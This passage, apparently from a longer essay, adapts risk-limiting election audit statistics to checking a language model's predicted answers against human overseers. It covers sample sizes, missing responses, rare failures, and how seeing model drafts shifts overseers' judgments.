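where v is the reported margin, here 0.1. If A didn't win, the average of x over all ballots is at most one half. A gambler can bet against this claim by multiplying the money by 1 + λ(x − 1/2) after each ballot, and the auditors confirm A's win when the money reaches 20 units.

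With the largest allowed bet, λ = 2, each matching ballot multiplies the money by 1.053, and 59 matches bring it to 20. But a single vote for B that the machine recorded as a vote for A would reduce the money to zero, so auditors who expect some errors bet less.

*Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (2021) explains that auditors may switch to a full hand count at any point, including when the evidence remains weak, because this can't increase the risk. If the hand count gives a different winner, it replaces the reported result. The risk limit therefore holds even if the machine's records are wrong. *You can do RLAs for IRV* (2020) describes the same property for elections in which voters rank the candidates.

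A project could use a language model's predictions the way auditors use machine records, though the predictions would reduce the sample size by less. When the true split is 55–45, auditors need to examine about 600 random ballots without machine records, or about 59 with nearly perfect ones. If a model predicts 15% of answers wrongly and its errors cancel out, the project needs about 370 clean answers. If all the errors favour A, a predicted 55–45 win for A is actually a 60–40 win for B, and the chance of confirming A is still at most 5%.

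If the audit fails, the project must also be able to ask everyone. Election officials can count the paper ballots by hand, but a project that has only simulated annotators has no human answers to go back to. Some overseers may also not reply. Election auditors have a method for missing ballots, nicknamed "phantoms to zombies", which treats each one as evidence against the reported winner. A project could treat missing answers the same way, but it would then need to collect more of the answers it can get.

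### What audits miss

Small audits often miss rare failures. If a model fails on 1% of questions, 59 random checks have a 55% chance of finding no failures. To rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence, an audit needs 299 random checks without an error. To rule out a rate of 0.1%, it needs 2,995. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) notes that errors in elections and financial accounts are usually zero or small but can occasionally be large, which makes some common approximations very inaccurate. A project that knows where a serious failure would occur should check that segment separately.

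Withholding drafts measures only the immediate effect of seeing one. Suppose new overseers match hidden drafts 62% of the time, but after weeks of reading drafts they absorb the model's standards and match hidden drafts 70% of the time. With an a of 0.4, they match visible drafts 82% of the time. The audit measures a shift of 12 points, although the model has raised their match rate by 20. To measure the whole effect, the project needs a comparison group that never sees drafts, assigned at random before the work begins.

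When people have no settled preference, the audit correctly detects that drafts sway them, but their clean answers can't reveal one. A 50–50 result could come from these people or from a group that is firmly divided.

Asking the same people again after a delay can separate these cases, since people with firm views will repeat them. But people who form an opinion on the spot may also repeat it if the question looks the same, and others may remember what they said. The project should therefore change the wording and swap the order of the two options. If people's choices change with the wording or the order, more clean answers won't produce a stable winner.
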